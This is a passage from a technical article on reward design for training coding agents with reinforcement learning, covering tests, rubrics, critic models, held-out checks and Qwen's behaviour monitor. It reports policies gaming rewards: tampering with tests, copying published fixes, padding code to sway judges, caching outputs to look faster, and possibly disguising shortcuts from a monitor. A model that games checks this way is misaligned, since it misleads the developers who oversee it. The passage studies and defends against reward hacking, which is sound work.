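The policy trained on this reward solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for the policy trained on tests alone. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on four other benchmarks.

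| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Poorly calibrated model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

Training with the combined reward raised scores by 1.5 to 2.5 points over tests alone, while a bad learned model lowered them by 8 to 15 points. Training with SWE-RM alone improved results faster than tests did at first, but less later on. It did about as well as tests on the four benchmarks in the table. All of these benchmarks use tests to judge whether a problem is solved, so the results don't show whether the extra solutions are robust.

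Under this formula, a patch that passes the tests always earns at least 1 and a finished patch that fails earns at most 1, so the learned score cannot rank a correct patch that the tests wrongly reject above a brittle one that passes. It can still rank passing patches against each other. With the weak tests and model 2 from the worked example, robust programs would earn 1.92, brittle ones 1.30 and failing ones 0.10, giving advantages of +1.23, +0.40 and −1.22. Training would therefore still favor brittle code at first, but would begin to discourage it once failing code became rare.

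Multiplying the test result by the learned score would act sooner. The rewards would be 0.92, 0.30 and 0, and the advantages +1.61, −0.12 and −0.96. But a group with no passing program would again provide no training signal, whereas adding the score still ranks failing attempts. That ranking helps if the reward model gives higher scores to nearly correct programs, but does harm if it gives the highest score to the longest program.

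Combining the learned model's score with test results helps most when the two make different mistakes. If the same weak tests supply both the labels and the reward, the learned model can recognise brittle code only through what it learned from other data. A developer with a limited number of strong tests might therefore use them to label training pairs, then use the learned model to score code on tasks with weaker tests. The developer should hold out some strongly tested tasks from both the labelling and the reinforcement learning to check the result.

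That check needs repeating as the policy changes. The Qwen team concludes in *The Verification Horizon* that no fixed reward stays effective as a policy becomes more capable. A reward model trained on early rollouts learns mostly from obvious failures, while later rollouts contain more programs that are nearly right. Labelling a fresh sample of rollouts with strong tests and retraining on the pairs the model gets wrong would keep its training data closer to the code it scores.

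## Scoring qualities that tests do not check

Even a strong test suite measures only how a program behaves on the tested inputs. Developers also want code that is secure, fits the rest of the project and is easy to extend. Training does not push a policy toward these qualities unless the reward scores them, and several recent studies show how often passing code lacks them.

### Passing code that is still unfit

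The most direct evidence comes from *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 pull requests (PRs, or proposed changes) that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified issues. The maintainers did not know whether a model or a person had written each change.

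They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted only 68% of them, although the projects had merged them all. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% became 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

Some of the rejected changes did not fix the issue or broke other code, which better tests might have caught. Others were verbose or ignored the project's standards, which few tests would catch. The models had one attempt and, unlike a typical human contributor, no chance to respond to comments. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

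Security flaws are even more common, at least on tasks chosen to invite them. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contains 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. In each task, the vulnerable code (a function, a file or a larger part of the project) has been removed, and an agent must rewrite it from a description that does not mention security. Hidden functional tests check whether the new code works, and hidden security tests attack the running program. Six frontier agents passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but none passed both sets on more than 25.1%. The researchers favoured complicated vulnerabilities in large projects, so these rates do not apply to ordinary code. In an earlier benchmark, *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, 57% of solutions written with Claude 4 Sonnet were functionally correct, but only 11.8% were secure.

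Many of the original security tests inspected the source text, and some would pass a program that merely contained the right comments. Security experts rewrote the tests, then checked that each suite still failed the vulnerable code when the lines of the real fix were pasted into it as comments.

Agents also copy flaws from the code around them. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave agents 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects. The two tasks in a pair were identical, but similar code elsewhere in the project was more secure in one than in the other. Agents wrote secure code 35.4 percentage points less often, on average, when the similar code was less secure. In a second experiment, agents wrote new web applications next to unrelated ones. Insecure neighbouring applications reduced how often agents wrote secure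 code by only 3.4 points compared with having no neighbouring applications.

Telling the agents to follow the existing style made them copy more vulnerabilities, so a reward for matching a project's conventions could make code less secure. But when Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw 69.9% of the time. A judge model that looks specifically for security flaws might therefore catch many that the policy writes.

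Maintainability is harder to measure because its effects appear only when someone changes the code. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), a benchmark from November, has agents keep building on their own earlier work. Each of its 69 tasks is a chain of 5 to 15 requests, or steps, such as those that take a Lua interpreter from version 5.1 to 5.5. There are 574 steps in all. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of the steps but completed only 18.5% of its attempts at whole tasks. Across all nine models, agents passed 70.2% of steps that followed a passed step and 14.1% of those that followed a failed one.

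These figures do not isolate the effect of poor maintainability. Some tasks are harder at every step, and most of the tests repeat earlier checks, so an unfixed bug can cause failures at several steps in a row. Starting each step from a reference solution would separate these causes, but the researchers have left that for future work. The design suggests scoring maintainability by giving an agent a follow-up request and testing the result. Agents spent a median of 45 minutes on each later step, so this method would suit occasional checks better than a reward for every rollout.

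### From a checklist to a reward

The usual way to score these qualities is with a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge model checks one at a time. (A learned reward model such as Themis-RM can also score qualities like readability.) Turning a rubric into a reward takes four steps:

1. Write criteria that each state one property of a good solution.
2. Give each criterion a weight for its importance.
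3. Ask the judge whether a rollout satisfies each criterion.
4. Divide the total weight of the satisfied criteria by the total weight of all the criteria.

With weights wᵢ and verdicts vᵢ of 0 or 1, the score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The training algorithm then uses S like any other reward. Here is a small rubric for the median task, applied to the upper-middle program and to a correct program that sorts the caller's list in place and has unclear variable names.

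| Criterion | Weight | Upper middle | Correct but untidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages the middle two values of an even-length list | 3 | no | yes |
| Raises an error for an empty list | 3 | yes | yes |
| Leaves the caller's list unchanged | 2 | yes | no |
| Uses clear names | 1 | yes | no |
| Score | | 6/9 = 0.67 | 6/9 = 0.67 |

A wrong program gets the same score as a correct one because a weighted average lets minor strengths offset a serious fault. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) addresses this by separating hard rules, which an acceptable answer must satisfy, from principles, which it can satisfy to a degree. Here, handling even-length lists correctly would be a hard rule, and using clear names would be a principle.

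*sudo L7* (2026) is a benchmark of 60 open-ended engineering tasks with expert-written rubrics. It sorts the criteria into four levels of severity, from the main purpose of the task down to details that rarely decide the outcome. A quarter of its 1,287 criteria check that the agent avoided a plausible mistake, such as breaking a neighbouring feature. Experts can write a median of 22 criteria per task by hand for 60 tasks, but not for the thousands used in training, so models have to write most training rubrics.

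### Rubrics written from the repository

A model that sees only the issue tends to write vague criteria, such as requiring a patch to touch the right code path. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, an agent first explores the repository, so it can name the class or method that needs to change. Its criteria cover the scope of the edit, the issue's requirements, the expected runtime behaviour, and "integrity", which concerns weakened tests and needless changes. A judge then reads each patch without running it.

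The researchers used these rubrics to pick one of 16 patches for each SWE-bench Verified task. The table shows how many of the chosen patches passed the benchmark's tests when Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B wrote the candidates.

| Method of choosing | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| At random | 39.6% |
| Tests written by an agent | 49.0% |
| Judge model without a rubric | 50.2% |
| Rubric written from the repository | 54.2% |
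| Perfect choice | 65.6% |

Writing the rubric without access to the repository lowered the result by 1.4 points, and by 4.0 points for patches from a weaker model.

The rubrics were less reliable when they marked down patches that passed the tests. The researchers had GPT-5 review criteria that these patches had failed. It classified 54% of them as useful, often because the patch had missed the root cause or an edge case. The other 46% were redundant, required one particular solution or had similar faults. A reward that penalised passing code for failing these criteria would be wrong nearly half the time. The researchers did not use the rubrics in reinforcement learning, where a policy could exploit them.

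In a follow-up, *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to score 7,291 patches from 15 systems. When one patch for a task passed and another failed, the passing patch scored higher about 83% of the time, counting ties as half. But 17.9% of failing patches scored at least as high as the average passing patch. The projects' own merged fixes averaged only 0.81, and 9.4% scored below 0.5.

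They also found that rubrics separated good patches from bad ones much less clearly for strong systems. The average score gap between passing and failing patches was 0.480 for the weakest system and 0.062 for the strongest, so a rubric that works early in training may stop helping as the policy improves. Rewriting the rubric changed a patch's score by about 0.11 on average, while repeated judgments under one rubric typically varied by only 0.02. All the rollouts in a GRPO group should therefore share a rubric. A rubric cost about 25 cents to generate and each judgment about half a cent, so scoring a group of 16 costs roughly 33 cents.

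Both studies evaluate rubrics mainly by how well they agree with tests, which is a poor way to check qualities that tests miss. Gerek and colleagues found that the integrity criteria barely separated passing patches from failing ones, but this could happen even if the criteria work, because a patch can leave the rest of the code tidy without fixing the bug. To find out whether such criteria measure anything useful, a developer would have to compare them with human reviews like those METR collected.

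### Judging a web page by using it

The Qwen team used rubrics in reinforcement learning on tasks that ask for a web page. Across its 671 test tasks, 37.7% of the checklist items concern whether the page works, and the rest cover qualities such as content, appearance and layout. The first judges in *The Verification Horizon* looked at screenshots, with or without the source code, but did not use the page.

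A judge that read both screenshots and code ranked eight models much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.91, where 1 means identical rankings. On individual comparisons between two pages, however, it agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time. Errors on single pages can cancel out in a ranking of models, but GRPO learns from comparisons between single pages, so the lower figure is more relevant to training. (How low it really is depends on how the team counted ties.)

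The policy soon found a way to exploit these judges. It wrote longer and longer styling code and JavaScript, which raised its scores without making the pages correspondingly better. The team then built a judge that operates the page:

1. A planning model reads the checklist and a description of the page, then writes a complete list of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form.
2. A program carries out the actions in a real browser and records what happens.
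3. The judge scores the page from frames of the recording, the source code and the checklist.

Planning every action in advance takes less compute than letting an agent decide each click, and avoids some of the errors that build up over many decisions. With this judge as the reward, code length stayed stable and the policy did better on test tasks than with either of the other judges. The team shows this as training curves and does not give the size of the difference.

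The new judge still reads the source code, so code length could in principle sway it too. But if a menu does not open, the recording will show that, however long the code is. The team also used the judge to select training examples from groups of four candidate pages. Fine-tuning a model on the selected pages raised its score on an internal human evaluation from 78 to 84.

Giving a judge tools does not ensure that it uses them well. For tasks that ask for a whole codebase, the team built an agent that turns the specification into a checklist and tests the program. Early versions often read the code without running it, or fixed bugs in the code they were supposed to grade. When choosing among up to four programs, the agent at first picked the one that did best on hidden tests 57.9% of the time. Better instructions raised this to 67.4%, but adding more rules lowered it to 59.6%.

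### Rubrics that bad work can satisfy

Comparing a rubric with actual attempts can reveal criteria it lacks. *RubricCraft* (2026) gives the example of a request to add a column of totals to one sheet of a workbook and leave the other sheets alone. The rubric checks that the column exists, that the totals are right and that no other sheet has changed. One attempt enters the totals as fixed numbers. It meets all three criteria, but the totals will be wrong as soon as someone edits a monthly figure.

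*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily an attacker can exploit generated rubrics. Its tasks are questions about a small set of documents, not code, and the documents do not support the answer each question asks for. One question asks for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no prevention trials, so an honest answer explains that they give no such probability. But the generated rubric gave full marks on one criterion for answering 0.0%, because its writer had treated missing evidence as evidence of no effect. An attacker that answered 0.0% scored 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

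The researchers counted a rubric as exploited if a dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one. Rubrics from 11 models were exploitable on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks. On 45 harder tasks, chosen because earlier rubrics had failed on them, the best model's rubrics were exploitable 36% of the time. The researchers' own rubrics, based on a list of the claims that the evidence permits and forbids, were never exploitable on these tasks. This shows that the tasks can be graded safely and that the generated rubrics are the weakness.

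The exact rates are uncertain because another model decided which answers were dishonest. Changing that model's setup moved the measured rate for one set of rubrics from 33.3% to as high as 75.6%. It is also unclear how well the results apply to code. The attacker could read the rubric, whereas a policy in training usually has to find the rubric's weaknesses by trial and error.

A code rubric could easily contain the same kind of mistake, though. If the model writing the rubric misunderstands how a function should behave, the rubric will reward code that makes the same mistake. Before training, a developer can use each rubric to score the reference solution and a few known bad solutions, then fix or discard any rubric that scores a bad solution above the reference.

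### A critic that names one likely failure

A fixed checklist covers only the problems its writer thought of. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead train a second model, the critic, to name one likely fault in each of the policy's solutions. An external checker then tests whether the fault is real. If it is, the critic earns a reward of 1 and the policy earns 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed.

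For the median program that drops duplicates, a good critic would propose the input [1, 1, 5]. The checker would run the program, see that it returns 3 instead of 1, and withhold the policy's reward. For the program that returns the upper of the two middle values, the critic would propose an even-length list.

The method works because a solution meets every requirement exactly when it meets the one it is most likely to fail. If R(c) is 1 when a solution meets requirement c and 0 otherwise, then

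$$\mathbf{1}\{R(c)=1 \text{ for every } c\} = \min_c R(c)$$

A perfect critic would always find the minimum, so a single check would give the same result as checking the whole list. A real critic misses some flaws. If it finds a flaw in a fraction d of wrong solutions, and the checker never fails correct ones, the reward has a Youden's index of d. The misses are likely to be systematic, so the policy could learn to write code with the flaws that the critic overlooks. Continuing to train the critic on the policy's latest solutions is meant to prevent this.

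The approach can greatly reduce checking. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to write eight-sentence biographies, the critic-based method called the fact checker about 77,000 times, compared with 439,000 for a method that checked every fact, and the biographies were slightly more accurate. On code, it used 9% of the training data and scored higher than the *ACECODER* methods, averaging 53.2 with the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 56.6 with the instruction-tuned version.

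These coding results concern correctness, and the method only works for flaws that can be checked. The checker could test for a proposed security flaw if it can run an attack. No program can determine whether a design will be hard to maintain, so a judge model would have to assess the critic's complaint, and the reward would be subject to that model's weaknesses.

### Developers' reactions as a training signal

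People who ask for code often notice problems that no rubric mentions. The Qwen team collected 125,528 working sessions between senior software engineers at its company and a coding assistant. The model Qwen-Plus labelled 535,737 rounds, each made up of a user's message and the assistant's response. A reply such as "no, revert it" counted as negative feedback on the assistant's previous work.

Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the rounds were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Engineers rarely praised good work and usually moved on to the next request, so a neutral label is weak evidence about quality. Negative feedback was clearer, and the labelling model was highly confident in 81.8% of the negative labels. Most complaints were about errors in carrying out the task (56.6%) or misunderstandings of the request (21.1%).

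The team first fine-tuned a model to imitate the sessions, giving less weight to responses that engineers had criticised. Reducing their weight to 0.8 raised the average score on three SWE-bench benchmarks from 41.8% to 44.4%. Reducing it to 0.5 lowered the score to 35.1%, and ignoring these responses altogether gave 37.2%. The criticised responses evidently still contained a lot worth learning.

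Reducing the weight only makes the model imitate bad responses less. To push it away from them, the team adapted a preference-learning method called KTO. For each response with a positive or negative label, the method compares the probability π under the current model with the probability π_ref under a frozen copy of the starting model:

$$r = \sum_t \log \frac{\pi(y_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t)}$$

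The sum runs over the response's tokens yₜ. Training raises r above a running average for responses that drew approval and lowers it below the average for those that drew complaints. The model still imitates neutral responses. Scores rose from 54.2% with plain imitation to 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 14.8% to 28.1% on an internal software benchmark.

These gains are large, but they were measured on task-completion benchmarks and don't show that the code became more secure or easier to maintain. An engineer will notice a wrong result immediately but may not discover a security flaw for months. Recorded reactions also cannot score new rollouts. A reward model trained on them could, but the team didn't build one because it expected the policy to exploit the model's errors.

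### Combining several scores

A developer who has both tests and a style score must combine them into one reward. Let t be 1 if a program passes all the tests and 0 otherwise, and let s be its style score, from 0 to 1. Suppose the median tests now reject the upper-middle program, and a GRPO group contains two rollouts of each kind below. Each cell gives the reward, with the advantage in brackets.

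| Program | t | s | Added: 0.4t + 0.6s | Multiplied: t × s | Small bonus: t × (0.8 + 0.2s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, neat | 1 | 0.9 | 0.94 (+1.41) | 0.90 (+1.69) | 0.98 (+1.15) |
| Correct, plain | 1 | 0.2 | 0.52 (−0.03) | 0.20 (−0.20) | 0.84 (+0.84) |
| Wrong, neat | 0 | 0.9 | 0.54 (+0.03) | 0 (−0.74) | 0 (−0.99) |
| Wrong, untidy | 0 | 0.2 | 0.12 (−1.41) | 0 (−0.74) | 0 (−0.99) |

When the scores are added with these weights, neat wrong code scores higher than plain correct code. In general, if the test result has weight a and style has weight b, this happens whenever b times the difference in style scores is greater than a. Keeping b no larger than a prevents this only if the test reward is all-or-nothing. The upper-middle program passes five of the six tests in the repaired suite, so under a pass-rate reward with equal weights, it would outscore a correct program if its style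 score were more than 0.17 higher.

The other two columns count style only for code that passes, so a wrong program that the tests catch can never outscore a passing one. Simple multiplication ranks plain correct code above wrong code but still gives it a negative advantage, because the neat correct programs raise the group's average. The small bonus avoids this while many rollouts are failing.

Zeng and colleagues use a similar rule for speed in *Multi-step SWE*. On tasks that ask for faster code, an agent earns a reward of 1 only if the output is correct and the code runs faster than the reference solution. In an early version of the benchmark, a function could appear 194 times faster by storing its outputs and returning them when an input was repeated. The benchmark now changes the inputs on every timed call to prevent this.

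Security especially needs a hard rule. Wu and colleagues point out in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* that a program that does nothing passes every security test, so adding a security score would reward empty programs. Requiring programs to pass both the functional and security tests prevents this. A hard rule can also cover serious misconduct, which the Qwen team penalises using a separate behaviour monitor.

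Once every rollout passes, their rewards differ only in style score, and GRPO magnifies even a small style bonus when it divides by the standard deviation. This helps if the tests are strong and the style score is accurate. But if the suite still has only the original three median tests, the small-bonus formula gives a neat upper-middle program 0.98 and a plain correct program 0.84, so training favours the brittle one. Developers should therefore strengthen the tests before adding a style score. Treating style scores as equal when they differ by less than the judge's normal variation would also stop GRPO from training on noise.

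## Noticing during training that reward and quality are separating

When reward rises during training, the policy may be writing more robust code or more brittle code that passes the tests, and the training record alone cannot show which. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) for pass/fail rewards that accept all correct code. The tests return the same rewards whether or not some of the rewarded programs are brittle, so an alarm based only on the training record would go off equally often in both cases. Detecting brittle code therefore requires information from outside the reward, such as results from held-out tests or a review by someone who understands the task.

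### A routine for a live run

1. At each checkpoint, sample rollouts on the training tasks and on tasks kept out of training.
2. Run held-out tests on the rewarded rollouts and record how many fail.
3. Read a sample of the failures to see whether the code or the held-out test is wrong. Read some rejected rollouts too, since they may include correct code.
4. Repair the reward if the failures are real and increasing.
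5. Replace any held-out tests that went into the repair, because they no longer measure the policy independently, and continue training.

Suppose a developer scores 1,000 rollouts at each of two checkpoints.

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded | 300 | 450 |
| Rewarded but fail held-out tests | 27 | 90 |
| Rewarded and pass held-out tests | 273 | 360 |
| Share of rewarded code that fails | 9% | 20% |

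The reward has gained 15 percentage points, but robust passes have gained only 8.7. Of the 150 additional rewarded programs, 63 (42%) fail the held-out tests. The policy has still improved. If p is the share of rollouts that earn a reward and q is the share of those that are brittle, the share of robust code is p(1 − q). Moya and colleagues show that it falls when

$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}$$

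that is, when the shift towards brittle code outweighs the rise in the pass rate. In this example, robust passes would drop below their earlier level only if more than 177 of the 450 rewarded programs were brittle.

It helps to track the number of failures as well as their share. If 600 programs earned a reward and 48 of them failed, the share would be 8%, lower than at the start, even though the policy would be writing more brittle code. Zhang similarly found that in the 800-step runs with the Llama model, the share of rewarded programs that were genuinely wrong fell mainly because the number of correct programs grew.

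Small samples can hide a change of this size. A developer who tests only 100 rewarded rollouts at each checkpoint would get 95% confidence intervals of about 5% to 16% and 13% to 29%, which overlap. The uncertainty is greater when failures cluster on a few tasks. Zhang's estimate that 47.6% of disputed programs were wrong has an interval of 36% to 61%, although it is based on 2,821 programs. Treating the programs as independent would have given 46% to 49%. A few rollouts from each of many tasks are therefore more informative than many from a few tasks.

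Failures are easy to misjudge. In Zhang's first blind check of 24 programs, 8 verdicts depended on properties of the tests rather than on the code. A second check also failed, because further evidence overturned 6 of 20 verdicts that the code was wrong. Zhang then wrote explicit rules for each task and applied them to every disputed program. Anyone comparing checkpoints should write such rules before reading the first sample, because otherwise a change in the reviewer's standards could look like a change in the policy.

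*SpecBench* (2026) uses the same kind of comparison to evaluate coding agents. It calculates a "reward hacking gap" from an agent's pass rates on validation tests and on held-out tests the agent never sees. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000.

### Repairing the reward and continuing

Once the review has found real errors, the developer has to decide which to fix first, and the number of errors is a poor guide. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) uses a scorer that accepts exactly one wrong answer on each of 64 prompts, and varies how many prompts share the same wrong answer. This leaves the initial false-positive rate unchanged but affects what the policy learns. True accuracy differed by up to 38 points between two repairs that removed the same number of errors. This supports first repairing the mistakes that recur across tasks.

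The results of the review can also feed directly into training. Moya and colleagues tested this on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The scorer checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two were correct. After ordinary GRPO training, the scorer accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers then checked accepted answers and added a correction that made the wrong ones less likely, leaving out the part of the correction that would have slowed the rise in reward. Accuracy reached 97.2% when they checked every accepted answer and 95.2% when they checked a quarter. So few checks were probably enough because the same trick, copying the hint, worked on every prompt. Errors that differ from task to task would be harder to correct this way.

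A policy that has already learned a trick may keep using it after the reward is repaired. Gupta and Joshi describe a test in which Egashira and colleagues alternated a flawed checker with a trusted one. When they used the trusted checker every tenth step, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing a collapse required using it every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trick. If held-out failures have risen sharply, restarting from a checkpoint before the rise is probably safer than repairing the reward and continuing.

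### Reading the two curves

The two curves here are the training reward and the share of rollouts that are robust according to the held-out tests.

| Reward | Robust code | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises equally | Real improvement | Keep sampling |
| Rises | Rises more slowly | Part of the gain is brittle code | Read the new failures |
| Rises | Stays flat | The policy is exploiting an error | Look for a habit shared across tasks |
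| Rises | Falls | Brittle code is displacing robust code | Stop, repair and return to an earlier checkpoint |
| Flat near its maximum | Stays flat | Nearly every rollout passes, so GRPO has little to learn from | Use stronger tests or harder tasks |
| Stays flat | Rises | The tests reject correct code | Read rejected rollouts |
| Rises slowly | Rises slowly | Random scoring errors or hard tasks | Score the same code twice |

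*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) produced several of these patterns in a setting where the true reward can be computed exactly. Its tasks use small programs that allow or block an action, such as access to a file. The model has to explain each decision by naming the features of the request that determined it. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the researchers could work out which features mattered. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on deliberately weakened rewards and recorded the true score of every rollout.

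The model started with a true score of 0.731 on new programs, and training on the exact reward raised it to 0.871. One weakened reward checked only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision. The model learned to name extra features, in one case eight when three were enough. Its reward reached 0.940 while its true score fell to 0.667. Another reward checked only whether the model stated the right decision. Nearly every rollout earned full marks almost immediately, 137 of the 150 steps had no learning signal, and the true score ended at 0.714.

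Other weakened rewards gave inaccurate scores but mostly ranked answers in the right order, and these did no harm. A steady gap between the curves is therefore less worrying than a growing one. The extra features did not make the explanations noticeably longer, so monitoring output length would not have revealed the problem. When the researchers repeated the experiment with other models and settings, all ten runs on the first weakened reward ended with a lower true score than training on the exact reward did, though the shortfall varied widely.

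Reward and quality can agree early in a run and separate later. Gupta and Joshi cite one run in which reward and true performance separated at about step 250 and another in which they separated near step 450. Hacking can also disappear and come back, as Wu and Tang found with policies that could alter their own evaluator, so sampling should continue after a repair appears to have worked.

### Qwen's behaviour monitor

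Held-out tests may miss shortcuts that produce a correct patch. An agent that finds and copies the project's published fix will pass any fair test without learning to debug. *The Verification Horizon* reports that the Qwen team encountered this problem when training a Qwen-Turbo model on repository tasks.

The team had already removed later commits from the repositories' histories and disabled network access for tasks that did not need it. It then reviewed rollouts to see which behaviours correlated with passing the tests. Overall, 60.0% of rollouts passed. The pass rate was lower for rollouts that tampered with the tests (47.3%) or the test machinery (41.5%), and higher for those that retrieved an existing solution (72.3%). Only 4.3% of rollouts retrieved a solution, but training was likely to make this more common because those rollouts passed more often.

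The team's monitor examines the whole rollout, including its commands, network access, version-control operations, edited files and final patch. It compares these with a list of suspicious patterns. Each entry in the list describes the evidence to look for, the risk and the response. A match lowers the reward. After each training interval, the team updates the list:

1. Sample rollouts from the current policy, favouring those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor.
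2. Have a reviewing agent look for new kinds of shortcut.
3. Add the ones that recur to the list and use the new list in the next interval.

In a comparison run without the monitor, the pass rate could keep rising while a growing share of successes relied on shortcuts. Late in training, the share of "clean" rollouts, the team's term for those that passed without triggering the monitor, fell sharply in this run but not in the monitored one. The table gives the final results, where total passes are the sum of clean and flagged passes.

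| Benchmark | Total passes, no monitor | Total passes, monitor | Clean passes, no monitor | Clean passes, monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8% | 65.7% | 36.5% | 65.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 74.5% | 67.2% | 50.7% | 66.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 54.0% | 50.4% | 33.4% | 50.3% |
| Average | 68.79% | 61.09% | 40.22% | 60.53% |

On average, the monitor cut flagged passes from 28.57% to 0.56% of rollouts. A developer comparing total pass rates would have chosen the unmonitored model on all three benchmarks, although it had far fewer clean passes.

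The gain in clean passes does not mean that the monitored model was better at solving tasks honestly. Without the monitor, 37.8% of rollouts triggered it, leaving 62.2% that did not, and about 65% of those passed. With the monitor, 98.7% of rollouts were clean and about 61% of them passed. Honest attempts therefore succeeded about as often in both runs, and the monitored model simply made many more of them. (The unmonitored model may have used shortcuts mainly on harder tasks, which would make its honest attempts look better than they were.)

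The team used the same monitor to penalise shortcuts in training and to classify results as clean. A success would count as clean if the policy used an unlisted shortcut or learned to disguise a listed one. The monitor could also flag an agent that looked something up and then wrote its own correct fix. The team gives no separate measurement of the monitor's accuracy, so the drop from 28.57% to 0.56% is strong evidence that the listed behaviours became rare, but weaker evidence that shortcuts in general did.

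### Honest code can still be wrong

A second experiment separates honesty from correctness. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, trained Qwen3-8B on programming-contest problems with tests that the agent could edit. The prompt told the agent to make the tests pass by any means necessary, so cheating was much more common than it would be under an ordinary prompt. The reward was

$$R - \lambda\psi$$

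where R is 1 if the visible tests pass and 0 otherwise, ψ is a monitor's estimate, from 0 to 1, that the agent cheated, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Most of the monitors were small classifiers that read the model's internal activations. A separate judge model, GPT-5.4, labelled the passing solutions, so the monitor did not mark its own work.

Without a penalty, 82% to 91% of passing solutions cheated, and only 5% to 8% of all attempts passed honestly. With a penalty (λ of 2 or 10), the researchers' monitor cut the share of passing solutions that cheated to between 1% and 5%, and honest passes rose to 27% to 32% of attempts. But only 16% to 17% of attempts passed honestly and also passed 12 hidden tests. Between a third and a half of the honest passes were therefore wrong, so held-out tests are still needed alongside a monitor for cheating.

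The penalty also has to be large enough. With λ at 0.5, a cheating solution that the monitor detects with certainty still gets a reward of 0.5, while an honest failure gets 0. At that setting, 81% of passing solutions cheated.

### How well models review code

A developer cannot read thousands of rollouts, so a model will usually do much of the reviewing. Its accuracy depends heavily on who wrote the code.

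In a side study, Zhang asked models to separate false positives from correct programs by reading the code without running it. Zhang measured their performance by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. On programs from the small models Zhang had trained, GPT-5.6 scored 0.96 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.89 to 0.90. Ranking programs by length alone scored at most 0.67.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro then reviewed their own programs and did much worse, scoring 0.62 and 0.64. To test whether the models were favouring their own work, Zhang had them review each other's programs too. All four combinations scored between 0.59 and 0.64, with no clear difference between reviewing one's own code and the other model's. The stronger models' mistakes seem to have been harder for either reviewer to spot.

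A reviewer with an AUC of 0.90 catches far more brittle programs than one with an AUC of 0.62. Suppose a reviewer scores the 450 rewarded programs from the later checkpoint, of which 90 are brittle, and its threshold is set so that it wrongly flags 10% of the 360 robust ones. If the scores for both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, a reviewer with an AUC of 0.90 catches about 63 of the 90 brittle programs. With an AUC of 0.62, it catches about 18, and two thirds of the programs it flags are robust.

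Even the figures of 0.62 and 0.64 may overstate how well the reviewers detect mistakes. About 80% of the false positives came from tasks with no correct program for comparison, so the reviewers may have been recognising tasks with weak tests rather than mistakes in the code. The study covers only two models' programs on one benchmark, and Zhang presents it as exploratory. Still, it suggests that a reviewer that works well early in training could become less reliable as the policy catches up with it in ability. Extra tests avoid some of this problem because they can expose mistakes in code that looks right.

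Comparing rollouts can help a reviewer detect cheating. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) presents 517 simulated sessions between a user and a coding agent. A model wrote the sessions, and three software engineers checked them. In 249 sessions the agent behaved honestly, and in the rest it cheated in one or more of 54 ways. The researchers scored reviewers with macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for the honest and cheating classes.

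The best reviewer in January 2026, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged sessions one at a time and 63% when it compared several. Random guessing would score about 50% on a set split this evenly. Claude Opus 4.5 never flagged an honest agent but missed most of the cheating when it judged single sessions, and its score rose 34 points when it compared ten. Newer models may do better. Reviewers were good at identifying mechanical hacks, such as modified tests, but poor at identifying those that depended on the purpose of the task. They also tended not to flag an agent if the user in the session had accepted its work.

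GRPO already produces several rollouts for each task, so such comparisons are easy to make during training. However, the reviewers identified hacks more accurately when most of the sessions in a group were honest. If a hack spreads through the policy, the honest examples disappear and the comparison becomes less useful. Keeping some rollouts from an earlier checkpoint for each task would provide something to compare the new ones with.

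### The claim that no fixed reward lasts

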